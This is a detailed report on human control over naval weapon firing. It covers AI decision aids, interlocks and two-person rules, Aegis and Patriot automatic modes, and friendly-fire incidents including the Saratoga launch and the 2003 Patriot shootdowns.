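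Rebellion Defense's Iris comes closer to the decision to fire. The company designed it to help sailors spot and track targets, predict their behaviour and assign weapons to them. In April 2025 Defense One reported plans to install prototypes on two US warships and test them in 2026. No test results appear to be public.

At an exercise near Hawaii in July 2026, the US Navy tried Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX, which analyses underwater sound. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) describes how helicopters dropped listening buoys and the software helped the crews identify the sounds the buoys picked up. Operators on the ground retrained the model on new sounds "in minutes", according to the company, and sent the update to the helicopter by encrypted link. The trial shows that the process can work during an exercise, but the company's account is not evidence of how often the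 identifications were right.

Britain has a longer record of trials. In 2021 the Royal Navy tested two programs at sea, according to the UK government at the time. Startle gave sailors alerts and recommendations about the air picture, and Sycoiea identified the nearest threat and how best to deal with it. A five-day trial in 2025 supported an earlier stage of development. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* explains that participants recorded infrared and radar data to develop and check future software for recognising targets.

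France has put prototype data hubs on several combat units. Marine Nationale's *Stratégie d'Intelligence Artificielle pour la Guerre Navale* (2025), the French Navy's AI strategy, describes the hubs' decision aids, which combine information from separate systems. The navy says the aids have demonstrated operational gains but gives no measurements. By 2030–2035 it wants to move from "man in the loop", in which people check partly automated work, to "man over the loop", in which they supervise machines that can work on their own. The strategy applies these terms to information processing in general, so they don't correspond exactly to levels of control over firing. Cols Bleus' *La stratégie SIGNAL appliquée au combat aéromaritime* (2025), published in the navy's magazine, illustrates the ambition with an invented battle that the French force wins. In it, AI identifies the threats, simulates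 engagements and recommends the best action, such as striking a target before it becomes threatening.

Retired Air Force general David Deptula, in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, says the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it. He was discussing military strikes in general. The distinction is harder to draw in a ship's air defence, because the supporting software has often built the list that the officer chooses from.

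### What the operator cannot see

The operator usually sees the recommended plan without the alternatives. In the worked case, the best plan left 4.4 and the next best 6.8, a comfortable margin. If the figures had been 4.4 and 4.5, a small error in one probability could have reversed the order, but a display that showed only the best plan would look the same. The operator also can't see tracks that a filter has discarded as noise, or options that the designers never gave the software, such as waiting thirty seconds for another IFF reply.

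The label "hostile" looks the same on the screen whether the probability that the contact is hostile is 9 per cent or 98 per cent. Babick, writing about maintenance software, wants an AI tool to show the pattern that led to its warning and how confident it is. That would help here too, but only if the figure shown is the probability that this particular contact is hostile. A classifier that displayed "99 per cent" because that is its general accuracy would make matters worse, especially for an officer already inclined to trust the machine. Frequent updates add to the difficulty, because sailors learn from experience which objects their equipment misidentifies, and a new weights file can make that knowledge out of date overnight.

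The origin of the information in a merged track may be the hardest thing to recover. A single track number may combine a position from one ship's radar, an identity from another ship and a speed averaged from both. The French strategy calls for a critical eye on information from allies, so that the navy can still make its own decisions. That requires officers to know where each piece came from. But an officer's screen looks the same whether two ships' classifiers independently labelled a track "hostile" or the second ship merely received the first one's label over the data link. In the earlier example, the chance that the track is hostile is 91 per cent in the first case and still 9 per cent in the second.

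## The firing control: keys, triggers and interlocks

After an officer decides that a track is hostile, the crew still has to use keys, buttons and switches to fire the weapon. The way engineers connect these controls determines how many people must act and what happens if one of them doesn't.

### One trigger for all the guns

In the nineteenth century, gun crews generally fired their own guns when they judged the moment right. Shells from one ship landed at different times, so an officer watching the splashes could not easily tell how far off the aim was. Central firing gave one person control of all the guns. At the Battle of the Yellow Sea in 1904, Hiroharu Kato, gunnery officer of the Japanese battleship Asahi, gave the order to fire by voice at the same point in each roll. From 1912 the Royal Navy designed battleships with a director high in the ship, from which one electric trigger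 could fire every gun that was ready.

On the US Navy's Iowa-class battleships, which date from the 1940s, the triggers were on the stable vertical, a large gyroscope deep in the hull. Naval Gazing's *Pictures* (2021), a photographic tour of USS Iowa, shows one trigger on the left and others on the right. The left trigger warned the crew of a coming salvo, and the right-hand ones fired it. The grips had different shapes so the operator could tell them apart by touch.

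In normal seas, power drives kept the barrels steady while the ship moved beneath them, and the operator could fire at any moment with a hand key. In rough seas the crew let the guns move with the ship, so the aim was right at only one angle of the deck. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery, Vol. 2* describes an automatic firing key for these conditions. The operator held the key closed once the guns were ready, but the guns fired only when the deck reached the chosen angle and a contact driven by the gyroscope swept past another contact, completing the circuit. The mechanism fired slightly early to allow for the shell's travel along the barrel.

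A person could not have timed the shot as well as the gyroscope. Suppose a ship rolls 5 degrees each way and takes 15 seconds to roll from one side to the other and back. At the midpoint of the roll, the deck is turning at about 2 degrees a second, so an operator who pulled the trigger a fifth of a second late would fire with the barrel about 0.4 degrees off. For the shell in the earlier example, aimed at a ship 8,000 m away, the range error would be roughly 360 m. In automatic mode, the operator gave permission to fire and the gyroscope set the moment of firing. The operator could withdraw permission by letting go, but had little time to reconsider because this ship passes its midpoint every 7.5 seconds.

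The textbook also describes two firing keys in series, so the guns fired only when both were closed. When the crew wanted the pointer in the director to do the firing, the operator at the gyroscope kept his own key closed, which left the pointer alone to decide when to fire.

Crews could also fire from the turrets, and by percussion if the electrical system failed. These alternatives kept the guns in action after damage to the central station, but also gave more people the means to fire by mistake.

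### The conditions for a missile launch

A missile ship has consoles instead of triggers. The details vary between systems, but a few kinds of control recur. A firing key is a physical key or switch that someone must set before the weapon can fire. An authorise button registers the firing authorisation. A fire inhibit switch blocks firing while it is on, regardless of what is pressed elsewhere. Hold fire is a command or control that stops an engagement or prevents the next shot.

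Put together, in simplified form, they give this rule:

fire = valid solution AND weapon ready AND key set AND authorised AND NOT inhibited

Each condition is an interlock, which blocks firing until the condition is met. Five conditions, each true or false, give 32 combinations, and the weapon fires in only one of them. Anyone who controls a single condition can therefore prevent a launch.

The last condition to become true determines when the weapon fires. On the battleship in automatic mode, that was the angle of the deck. On a missile ship it is usually a button press, but only because the crew have already met the other conditions. If an officer sets the key at the start of a watch and leaves it set, the key no longer makes anyone stop and think.

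Like the firing solution, the rule doesn't include the target's identity. Engineers could add "identity confirmed" as a sixth condition, but the circuit would register only that someone had pressed a button with that label.

Designers add physical barriers where a mistake would be worst. The launch canister for the conventional Tomahawk cruise missile had an ordinary enabling switch, but the nuclear version had a similar switch that needed a key, to prevent anyone from selecting and launching a nuclear missile by accident.

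The equipment may fail to enforce the rule, though. On 6 September 1982 the Danish frigate Peder Skram launched a Harpoon anti-ship missile while one of the navy's leading experts was testing the system. According to the manuals, the missile could not launch unless someone had put the launch key in the control panel and turned it. The key was in the captain's safe, as Balsved recounts in *Missile Incident at Lumsaas (1982)*. The missile flew 34 km and exploded among holiday cottages, destroying four and damaging about 130 others, but nobody was hurt.

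The Danish Navy's legal officer at first blamed a technical failure. A week later the head of its equipment command blamed the expert, who admitted that he might have ignored some blinking lights. A court of inquiry held the expert solely responsible. Balsved considers him a scapegoat and points out that the destroyer USS Coontz had launched a Harpoon in a similar test a year earlier. The manufacturer had then warned the US Navy that departing from the procedures could cause a launch, but the Danish Navy did not know about the warning. Whoever was right, and whatever the manual stated, the key was not necessary for a launch if a tester's error could launch a missile while the key was in a safe.

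### What happens if nobody acts

Designers can connect the same button in ways that give opposite results when the operator does nothing.

| Design | Nobody touches the control | The operator lets go or passes out | The likelier result of inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press to fire | No shot | No shot, unless already fired | A real attacker gets through |
| Hold to fire | No shot | Firing stops | A real attacker gets through |
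| Press to stop | The weapon fires | The weapon fires | The ship shoots the wrong object |

Suppose an operator misses 1 prompt in 20 because of tiredness or competing tasks. With press to fire, the ship fails to engage 5 per cent of the attackers it should have engaged. With press to stop, 5 per cent of the shots that the operator should have stopped go ahead. The operator is equally attentive in both cases, so the designer's choice of control determines whether the lapses endanger the ship or those wrongly fired on. Ships' automatic modes use press to stop, which puts the operator on the loop.

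A hold-to-fire control suits guns, which fire repeatedly, because releasing it prevents the next round. It is less useful for a missile that leaves a second after the operator presses the button. An order to hold fire cannot bring a missile back either. After the Harpoon left Peder Skram, the crew could only wait four minutes for it to come down.

### Two controls in series

The usual protection against a mistaken launch is a second control. Suppose a control closes wrongly 1 time in 1,000 and fails to close 1 time in 100 when the crew want to fire. Failures to close include a broken switch, an absent operator and an operator who hesitates too long. With two such controls in series, both must close wrongly before the weapon fires by mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance is

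1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

But both must also work when the ship needs to fire, and the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent

For most purposes, the second control is an excellent trade-off because it makes mistaken firing a thousand times rarer while roughly doubling the chance of failing to fire.

The one-in-a-million figure is unreliable because two people who rely on the same false report tend to make the same mistake, as do two classifiers that use the same radar data. The table shows how the chance of a mistaken launch changes with the share of each person's errors caused by false information that reaches both people.

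| Share of errors with a common cause | Chance that both controls close wrongly | Chance of failing to fire |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 2% |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 2% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 2% |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Even when only 1 per cent of errors have a common cause, mistaken launches are eleven times as frequent as the simple multiplication gives. In the bottom row, the second control provides no protection but still adds failures to fire.

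Something close to the bottom row happened on the American aircraft carrier USS Saratoga in October 1992, during a NATO exercise in the Mediterranean. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* retells the findings of the court of inquiry. An officer had planned a simulated missile attack on three allied ships playing the enemy, but had not made sure that everyone taking part was briefed. Shortly after 23:30 a supervisor woke the missile crew. Without being told that it was a drill, one sailor went to a console in the combat centre and relayed orders to two others at the launcher, who had no line to anyone else in the centre.

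He asked for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles, a phrase that he and the launcher crew had learned meant a real engagement. The tactical action officer and the weapons coordinator did not know this and gave permission. The sailor at the launcher's radar console asked whether this was the real thing, and the relaying sailor said it was, without checking with either officer.

The launcher crew then set the switches from "inhibit" to "arm", turned the safety plugs to "operate", engaged the "firing authorized" button and pushed the fire button. Two missiles hit the bridge of the Turkish warship Muavenet, killing five people, including the ship's captain, and seriously injuring thirteen.

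The interlocks worked as designed. The officers had given permission for a simulation, but the launcher crew carried out an attack, so the circuit registered an authorisation that no officer had meant to give. The sailor at the radar console tried to check, but the only person he could ask was already mistaken. The court did not blame the operator who pushed the button, whom it described as "the 'trigger' directed by others".

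The court recommended that sailors repeat orders back. This alone would not have helped much, because a sailor who repeated "arm and tune" perfectly would still have understood it differently from the officer. The court also recommended standard terms and a checklist for drills, which address that misunderstanding more directly.

### Several presses by one person

On 1 July 2016, a Taiwanese navy corvette in Kaohsiung accidentally launched a Hsiung Feng III missile before an exercise. It hit a fishing boat, killing the captain and injuring three of the crew. Prosecutors found that a petty officer, alone in the control room for up to seven minutes, had decided to practise. AFP's *'Missile practice' caused deadly Taiwan misfire* (2016) quotes their finding that he pressed "allow launch", "launch missile" and "confirm" without noticing that two missiles were in live-fire mode.

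Requiring three button presses to fire guards against accidental presses, such as a bump from an elbow, but not against an operator's mistaken belief that the system is only simulating a launch. An operator who believes this has no reason to stop at the second or third press, so the three errors are not independent. If they were, and each happened 1 time in 1,000, all three would happen together 1 time in a billion.

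The Taipei Times (2016) reported that the petty officer's supervisor left the room, although protocol required the supervisor to stay with him throughout. A second person might have noticed the mistake. The supervisor had also misunderstood ambiguous orders and thought the crew were to prepare all four missiles, so the petty officer connected four "fire plugs", which carry launch orders to the missiles, instead of two. Only two of the missiles had safety devices.

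Taiwan's defence ministry said this missile has no launch key, according to the Liberty Times (2016). A key held by the supervisor would probably have prevented the launch, because he would have had to come back and turn it. The rules required him to be present, but the firing circuit worked without him. The ministry promised to redesign the system.

With two-person firing, the weapon physically cannot be fired unless a second person is present. The strictest versions put the controls too far apart for one person to work both. This protects well against a sailor who acts alone, whether through confusion or malice. It would not have protected Muavenet, because several people took part in that firing and none of them knew both that the exercise was a drill and that the missiles were live.

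### Keeping ships from firing in peacetime

The Saratoga launch led the US Navy to adopt weapon postures, which set how many steps separate each weapon from firing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Systems Postures Purpose*, one of the Navy training slides that cite guidance from 1994, commanders use postures to prevent accidental firings and to control how ready weapons are across a force.

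In the strictest posture, which the slide *Weapon Posture 3* recommends for home port and local waters, the crew lock away the ammunition and remove the firing devices, which the captain keeps. Making the weapons ready again may take several hours. In the middle posture, for routine steaming on deployment, authorised crew members hold the firing devices but do not install them. The slide *Weapon Posture 2* allows several minutes to make the weapons ready. In the least strict posture, the devices are installed and, at the commander's discretion, the fire control system may be set to engage automatically. The slide *Weapon Posture 1* adds that sailors must still take some action before anything can fire.

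The attack aircraft in the earlier example, only 160 seconds away, would arrive before the crew could finish even the shorter change. The slide *Weapon Postures & ROE* acknowledges that a posture "may impede ability to defend own ship" and leaves it to the captain to raise the ship's readiness in time, so a captain who wrongly expects no attack may be unable to shoot back.

The earlier figures show why navies accept this risk in peacetime. Suppose that over several years of peace a ship has 10,000 occasions when somebody could launch a weapon by mistake and one when it needs to fire. With one control, the expected number of mistaken launches is 10 and of failures to fire 0.01. A second, independent control cuts the mistaken launches to 0.01 and raises the failures only to 0.02. Now suppose a short war with 10 occasions for a mistake and 100 for a justified shot. The second control prevents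 about 0.01 mistaken launches and adds one failure to fire. These numbers are invented, but they show why crews are expected to stop using the postures described in the slide *Weapon System Postures* when the alert level rises.

It is harder to tell whether postures have made ships safer. The training notes record more than 15 major weapons accidents and incidents in the fleet since postures came in, but not how many of these happened on ships that had kept to their posture, or how many there were before.

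### Slips and mistaken beliefs

Published design standards mostly protect against slips, in which someone operates a control unintentionally. The Department of Defense's *Human Engineering Design Criteria for Military Systems, Equipment and Facilities* (1992) required a channel or cover guard wherever "it is imperative to prevent accidental actuation". An open guard must not obstruct the control it protects or those beside it. The standard also required a click, a snap or a light to show that the control has worked, so that the operator does not press it again thinking it failed.

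NASA has a broader rule that space systems must tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator without a catastrophe. An analysis of likely human errors determines whether to protect against two or more. Applied to a warship, this rule would exclude any arrangement in which one accidental press launches a missile.

Designers of weapon software commonly require at least two different actions to start a launch but only one to cancel it. The Pentagon has had a general manual for such work since 1999, the *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) in its revised edition. This rule makes sense when a needless cancellation does little harm, as in a test or a drill. In a missile attack, a crew who cancel by accident may not have time to start again, so the state that engineers call "safe" can endanger the ship.

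A cover guard can't stop someone who lifts it on purpose, and on Saratoga every press was deliberate. The Taiwanese accounts conflict on whether the launch was deliberate. The navy's chief of staff said the petty officer hit the launch button by accident, while the prosecutors listed three presses in order. Three accidental presses in the right order are unlikely, so a mistaken belief seems the better explanation.

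Some equipment can alert an officer who is mistaken about whether he is in a drill. On the ballistic missile submarine USS Pennsylvania, Sagalyn, reporting for PBS NewsHour, watched a drill in which the weapons officer held a black trigger shaped like a joystick. The trigger that fires a missile is red. The colour gives an officer a reason to stop if he is holding the red trigger in what he thinks is a drill, or the black one when he expects to fire. Neither Saratoga's launcher crew nor the Taiwanese petty officer had such a clear sign of whether a press would be a rehearsal or a launch.

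### Firing over a radio link

On an uncrewed vessel, the person with the firing control may be on another ship or ashore. The same conditions for firing apply, but at least one of them now depends on a radio signal, which an enemy can jam or try to imitate. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* was meant to establish basic operational safety requirements for such systems, for use alongside the department's general system safety standard.

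If the link is down 5 per cent of the time and the operator's control fails 1 per cent of the time, about 6 per cent of commands will not reach the vessel. When the operator must press to fire, a lost command means the vessel does not fire when it should. When the vessel fires unless the operator presses to stop, a lost command means it fires when it should not. An enemy who jams the link therefore disarms a press-to-fire vessel, whereas a press-to-stop vessel can still fire and the operator can no longer stop it.

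Hold to fire looks like a good compromise, because the vessel can treat a broken link as a released trigger. The vessel needs regular messages confirming that the operator is still holding the trigger, and the designers must decide how many it can miss before it stops firing. Suppose it expects one message a second and loses 5 per cent of them at random. If one missing message stops the engagement, a 30-second engagement has a 79 per cent chance of an unwanted stop. If the vessel waits for three missing messages in a row, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent, but it may go on firing for up to three seconds after the operator lets go. Jamming can block many messages in a row, so unwanted stops would be much more common under attack.

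Keys are also less useful on uncrewed vessels. On a crewed ship, the captain can lock the firing devices in a safe and later send a sailor to install them. On an uncrewed vessel, someone has to install them before it sails or go aboard at sea to do so. Otherwise the "key" is a coded message, and software replaces the physical separation that makes a key useful.

### One control or several

A single final control is quick to use, has fewer parts to fail and leaves no doubt about who used it. When several people must act, each may assume that someone else has checked. But the person who operates a single control may only be carrying out an order, as on Saratoga, where the operator could not independently tell friend from enemy. A single control makes responsibility clear only if the person holding it also has the information to judge the order and the authority to refuse it.

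Multiple controls are useful when they catch different errors. A key held by someone outside the room would probably have stopped the Taiwanese launch, while a fourth button on the same console would not. How the controls are combined also matters. If firing requires any two of three independent people to agree, then on the earlier figures mistaken launches occur about 3 times in a million and failures to fire about 3 times in 10,000, both lower than with a single control. However, this arrangement needs three people with separate sources of information, and a combat centre under attack is unlikely to have them available.

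An arrangement that causes fewer failures to fire than requiring two permissions leaves the firing control with one person and lets another stop the shot. If the second person stops nine mistaken launches in ten and wrongly stops 1 proper launch in 1,000, mistaken launches fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, while failures to fire rise only from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Two permissions in series protect far better against mistaken launches if they are truly independent. But if even a tenth of the errors have a common cause, they prevent no more mistaken launches than the veto and result in nearly twice as many failures to fire. The veto also depends on information, because a second person who shares the first's false picture will not use it.

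The tactical action officer on Saratoga knew that the attack was a drill. He gave his last order at about 00:03, and the missiles left at 00:04:41, so he had roughly a minute and a half to stop them. But he was not on the line to the launcher and did not know that the crew were preparing to fire. The court recommended new control equipment that would connect these stations and let the tactical action officer and the weapons coordinator cancel a shot.

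## When the system waits for a person and when it fires unless stopped

The power to cancel a shot matters most when a ship's weapons can fire without an order. Young (1992) explains in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* that once navies had radar-directed anti-aircraft weapons, crews could no longer control the whole process from detection to engagement by hand, because the radar and missile needed constant correction from a computer. Navies also let some of these computers fire the weapons, because an incoming missile may leave too little time for anyone to give the order.

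### What each mode does

Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, visited the US Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia for his book *Army of None* (2018). Its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, explained the four settings that control how Aegis engages a track. The table compares them with the modes of two other systems. The Ship Self-Defense System links the sensors and weapons of ships without Aegis, mainly aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radars, meant for missiles that have got past a ship's other defences.

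| System and mode | What the system does alone | What a person must do | How a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, manual | Tracks objects | Direct the engagement and fire | Give no order |
| Aegis, Semi-Auto | Also works out part of the firing solution | Decide and fire | Give no order |
| Aegis, Auto SM | Also carries out more of the steps before launch | Take one positive action to fire | Give no order |
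| Aegis, Auto-Special | Fires at tracks that meet set conditions | Nothing | Block firing, or destroy the missile in flight |
| Ship Self-Defense System, decision aid | Combines tracks, ranks threats, recommends a weapon | Decide and fire | Ignore the recommendation |
| Ship Self-Defense System, automatic | Fires weapons, jams radars, launches decoys | Nothing | Hold fire, or leave automatic mode |
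| Phalanx, manual | Searches, tracks, recommends firing | Press to fire | Give no order |
| Phalanx, automatic | Fires at incoming objects that meet set conditions | Nothing | Hold fire, or leave automatic mode |

Despite its name, Auto SM waits for a person to authorise firing (human in the loop). Auto-Special and the automatic modes of the other two systems fire unless the crew stops them (human on the loop).

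The Ship Self-Defense System can respond to a threat with a missile, a jamming signal, a decoy or a combination of these. If it mistakes an airliner for a threat and launches a decoy, nobody is harmed, so there is much less reason to require a person's approval for a decoy than for a missile.

In a 2018 Carnegie Council talk, *Army of None*, Scharre explained that Phalanx checks an object's speed, height and radar signature. He said that ships do not sail around with it in automatic mode in peacetime, and that at least 30 countries use systems with such a mode. If the gun opens fire at 1.5 km, a missile flying at 300 m/s is five seconds from the ship. An operator can order hold fire in that time, but probably only if he was already watching the track and had begun to doubt it.

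Galluch had a crew demonstrate each Aegis setting on a simulator. The manual shot took well under a minute, although three sailors reported each step aloud. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missile launched within what Scharre called "a handful of heartbeats". Even then, the tactical action officer kept a hand on the key that disables firing, turned it to let the system shoot, and turned it back as soon as the missile launched. In the last run, Galluch ordered the crew to abort after launch, and they destroyed the simulated missile in flight.

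The demonstration shows that a crew can use the automatic mode for one shot at a time and keep control between shots. But the crew faced only one track in each run, and expected it. Crews need Auto-Special most when many missiles arrive together, and an officer who turned the key off after each launch would then block the next launch.

### Writing the rule before the target appears

A doctrine statement specifies which tracks each Aegis setting applies to. A captain can require approval for shots at aircraft while letting the system fire by itself at cruise missiles. According to Scharre, the officers and senior sailors who work on Aegis start drafting the statements months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region. The captain approves them. Only the captain may activate them, unless written orders delegate that authority to the tactical action officer.

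Here is an invented example in plain words:

*If an object is approaching the ship from the east, below 100 m and faster than 250 m/s, and has not answered IFF as a friend, fire at it without asking.*

A sea-skimming missile at 300 m/s meets these conditions. An airliner at 10,000 m and a drone at 50 m/s do not, so the crew would decide whether to fire at those. A friendly jet with a broken transponder, returning low and fast from the east, also meets them. In effect, the captain decided to fire at that jet when approving the rule, perhaps three months earlier and without foreseeing this case. Nobody will reconsider that decision unless someone notices the mistake within seconds.

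The captain could raise the rule's minimum speed to 320 m/s to spare slower jets, but the rule would then also exclude the 300 m/s missile. Requiring approval to fire on aircraft would help only if the system could tell this jet from a missile, and here the jet looks like a missile.

Writing the rule in advance lets the captain take advice, argue over each number and see how several statements overlap, none of which is possible in the last ten seconds. Scharre says that Aegis automation captures the captain's intent. It does capture the captain's general policy, but the captain cannot have formed an intention about a particular aircraft before anyone had seen it.

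A captain who activates the statement because an attack seems likely is deciding closer to the event, and knows much more than when drafting it. Galluch said that he had sailed in the Gulf for months at a time with no weapons doctrine active, but with statements tested and ready to switch on in seconds. If a captain leaves a statement on for a week, its use depends on a judgement about a situation that may have passed.

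When a ship reaches its operating area, the crew first run the statements with firing disabled, to see whether any ordinary traffic would set them off. Suppose a statement matches none of 2,000 harmless tracks. If later traffic resembles the test traffic, the crew can be about 95 per cent confident that the statement would match fewer than 3 in 2,000 harmless tracks, or 0.15 per cent. That is reassuring for a short patrol, but the US-led coalition flew 41,000 sorties in the early part of the 2003 Iraq war, and a rate of 0.15 per cent would mean matching about 60 of them. It is also doubtful that wartime traffic would resemble the test traffic, since peacetime traffic includes few damaged jets hurrying home.

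### How many seconds there are

Suppose a ship's radar is 20 m above the sea and a missile is flying at 5 m. The radar cannot detect the missile until it comes over the horizon. With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres is

4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 27.6

Suppose also that the crew must hit the missile no closer than 5 km from the ship. An interceptor that averages 900 m/s takes about 5.6 seconds to fly that far, and the system needs 10 seconds to form a track. If the missile flies at *v* metres per second, the time left to decide is

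(27,600 − 5,000) / *v* − 5.6 − 10

The missile leaves about 60 seconds at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, and about 11 seconds at 850 m/s. The time falls by more than 80% although the speed less than triples, because tracking and the interceptor's flight take 15.6 seconds in both cases.

These figures are illustrative and describe no particular ship. The table shows how the answer changes with the situation.

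| Situation | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| One missile, one shot | 60 s | 11 s |
| One missile, with time for a second shot if the first misses | 46 s | None |
| Four missiles together, one decision at a time | 15 s each | 2.8 s each |
| Eight missiles together, one decision at a time | 7.5 s each | 1.4 s each |
| One missile, detected by a radar 300 m up | 236 s | 73 s |

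The second row includes five seconds for checking whether the first interceptor hit. The ship gets no second shot against the faster missile at 5 km or beyond, even if nobody spends any time deciding, so automatic firing would not provide one either.

The crew in the demonstration fired manually in well under a minute, quick enough to engage one slow missile. A crew who needed more than 11 seconds would be too late for the fast missile. But Galluch said a crew can launch within seconds even in manual mode, so an alert crew who had already decided what to do might fire in time.

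When several missiles arrive at once, an officer cannot decide on each one separately. Galluch described a watch of ten or twelve people who might be fighting small boats, controlling fighters and launching a helicopter while cruise missiles came in from different directions. He wanted a person in the loop as much as possible, but said "there comes a time when you can get overwhelmed". An officer could save time by approving all the tracks in one order, but that order would also cover any friendly aircraft among them.

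The time available to decide depends on the sensor's height as well as the missile's speed, as the last row of the table shows. A helicopter's radar 300 m above the ship would detect the same fast missile about 80 km away, leaving 73 seconds instead of 11. This can sometimes give a person enough time to decide, provided the helicopter is already in the air and the ship can use its data.

Automatic firing can also waste time that a person could have used. Against the slow missile, Auto-Special would fire within seconds of forming a track, although the crew could have spent most of a minute checking the target. An early shot does leave time for another, and an officer could still destroy the interceptor in flight if something on the screen showed that the target was a mistake. The officer would have about 20 seconds to do this before the interceptor reached the slow missile, and 11 before it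 reached the fast one.

In *Trust in the Machine* (2019), Montgomery, a US Navy commander, argues for automatic firing with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS Nitze. The ship is passing a Chinese-held reef with its weapons disabled and Aegis set to wait for an operator's permission. Missiles flying at three times the speed of sound hit it within seconds of the warning. By the figures above, a single missile at that speed would leave six to seven seconds to decide, so the story is plausible. But Montgomery acknowledges that China could mistake an unintended launch near the reef for an attack. The captain must therefore choose, before any missile appears, whether to risk losing the ship or accidentally starting a conflict.

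### The Patriot losses of 2003

The main case of misplaced trust in automatic engagement involves a land-based system, Patriot, which the US Army uses to shoot down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot over more than 35 years, recounts its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). One of the contractor's engineers told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more objects to misidentify. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but during the 1991 Gulf War they used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for step-by-step control. Afterwards the Army came to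 rely on it.

On 22 March 2003, two days after the invasion of Iraq began, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it started to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes on radar signals) flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

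The British inquiry's summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), lists many causes. It concludes that the Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure. The battery had not loaded the codes for another IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from all over the world, but the inquiry thought it should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.

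An Aegis captain can adjust the system's rules through a doctrine statement. Scharre points out that Patriot operators in 2003 had only a handful of modes, with rules that designers had written years earlier.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, and they chose to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed the rules of engagement and were not negligent. The British inquiry agreed that they had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes.

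After this loss, commanders wanted a further check before each shot. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Nathan White, died.

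Every other condition for firing was already met, so readying the launchers fired the weapon. The commanders had added a human step without making sure that the person taking it knew what it would do.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. US Central Command took more than 20 months to release its own findings. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, told Ricks that he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

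The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight clear successes and one probable one. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period, and two friendly aircraft were shot down, an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 sorties. But US crews made only 11 engagements in all, so 18 per cent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. The two rates differ so widely because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles, as harmless tracks did in the example of the "99 per cent accurate" classifier.

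The board blamed poor IFF performance, weak links between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. It recommended giving operators more control. Exercises had already revealed the IFF problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

Hawley's earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), says operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this knowledge did not reach training or operating procedures. The Army's inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. A briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also admitted that officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of their ability to follow all the aircraft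 around them.

Ding (2024) accepts that human error played a part but places more of the responsibility on the senior procurement officials and contractors who decided how the software was developed. The two explanations are compatible, because better software would have produced fewer false labels and better training would have given the crews a reason to doubt the ones that remained.

After the second loss, the US Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives before crews can get permission, so the restriction effectively removed Patriot from the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

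### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, proposed in *Hands on the Trigger* that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The law would exempt time-critical defensive systems.

The group argues that someone with too little time to understand a recommendation is only watching the machine act. It cites research suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time keeps helping until about seven. The law would also make waiting for a person the default, so commanders would have to justify doing without one. That would be a real change from current US policy, which has no human-in-the-loop requirement, as Horowitz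 (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

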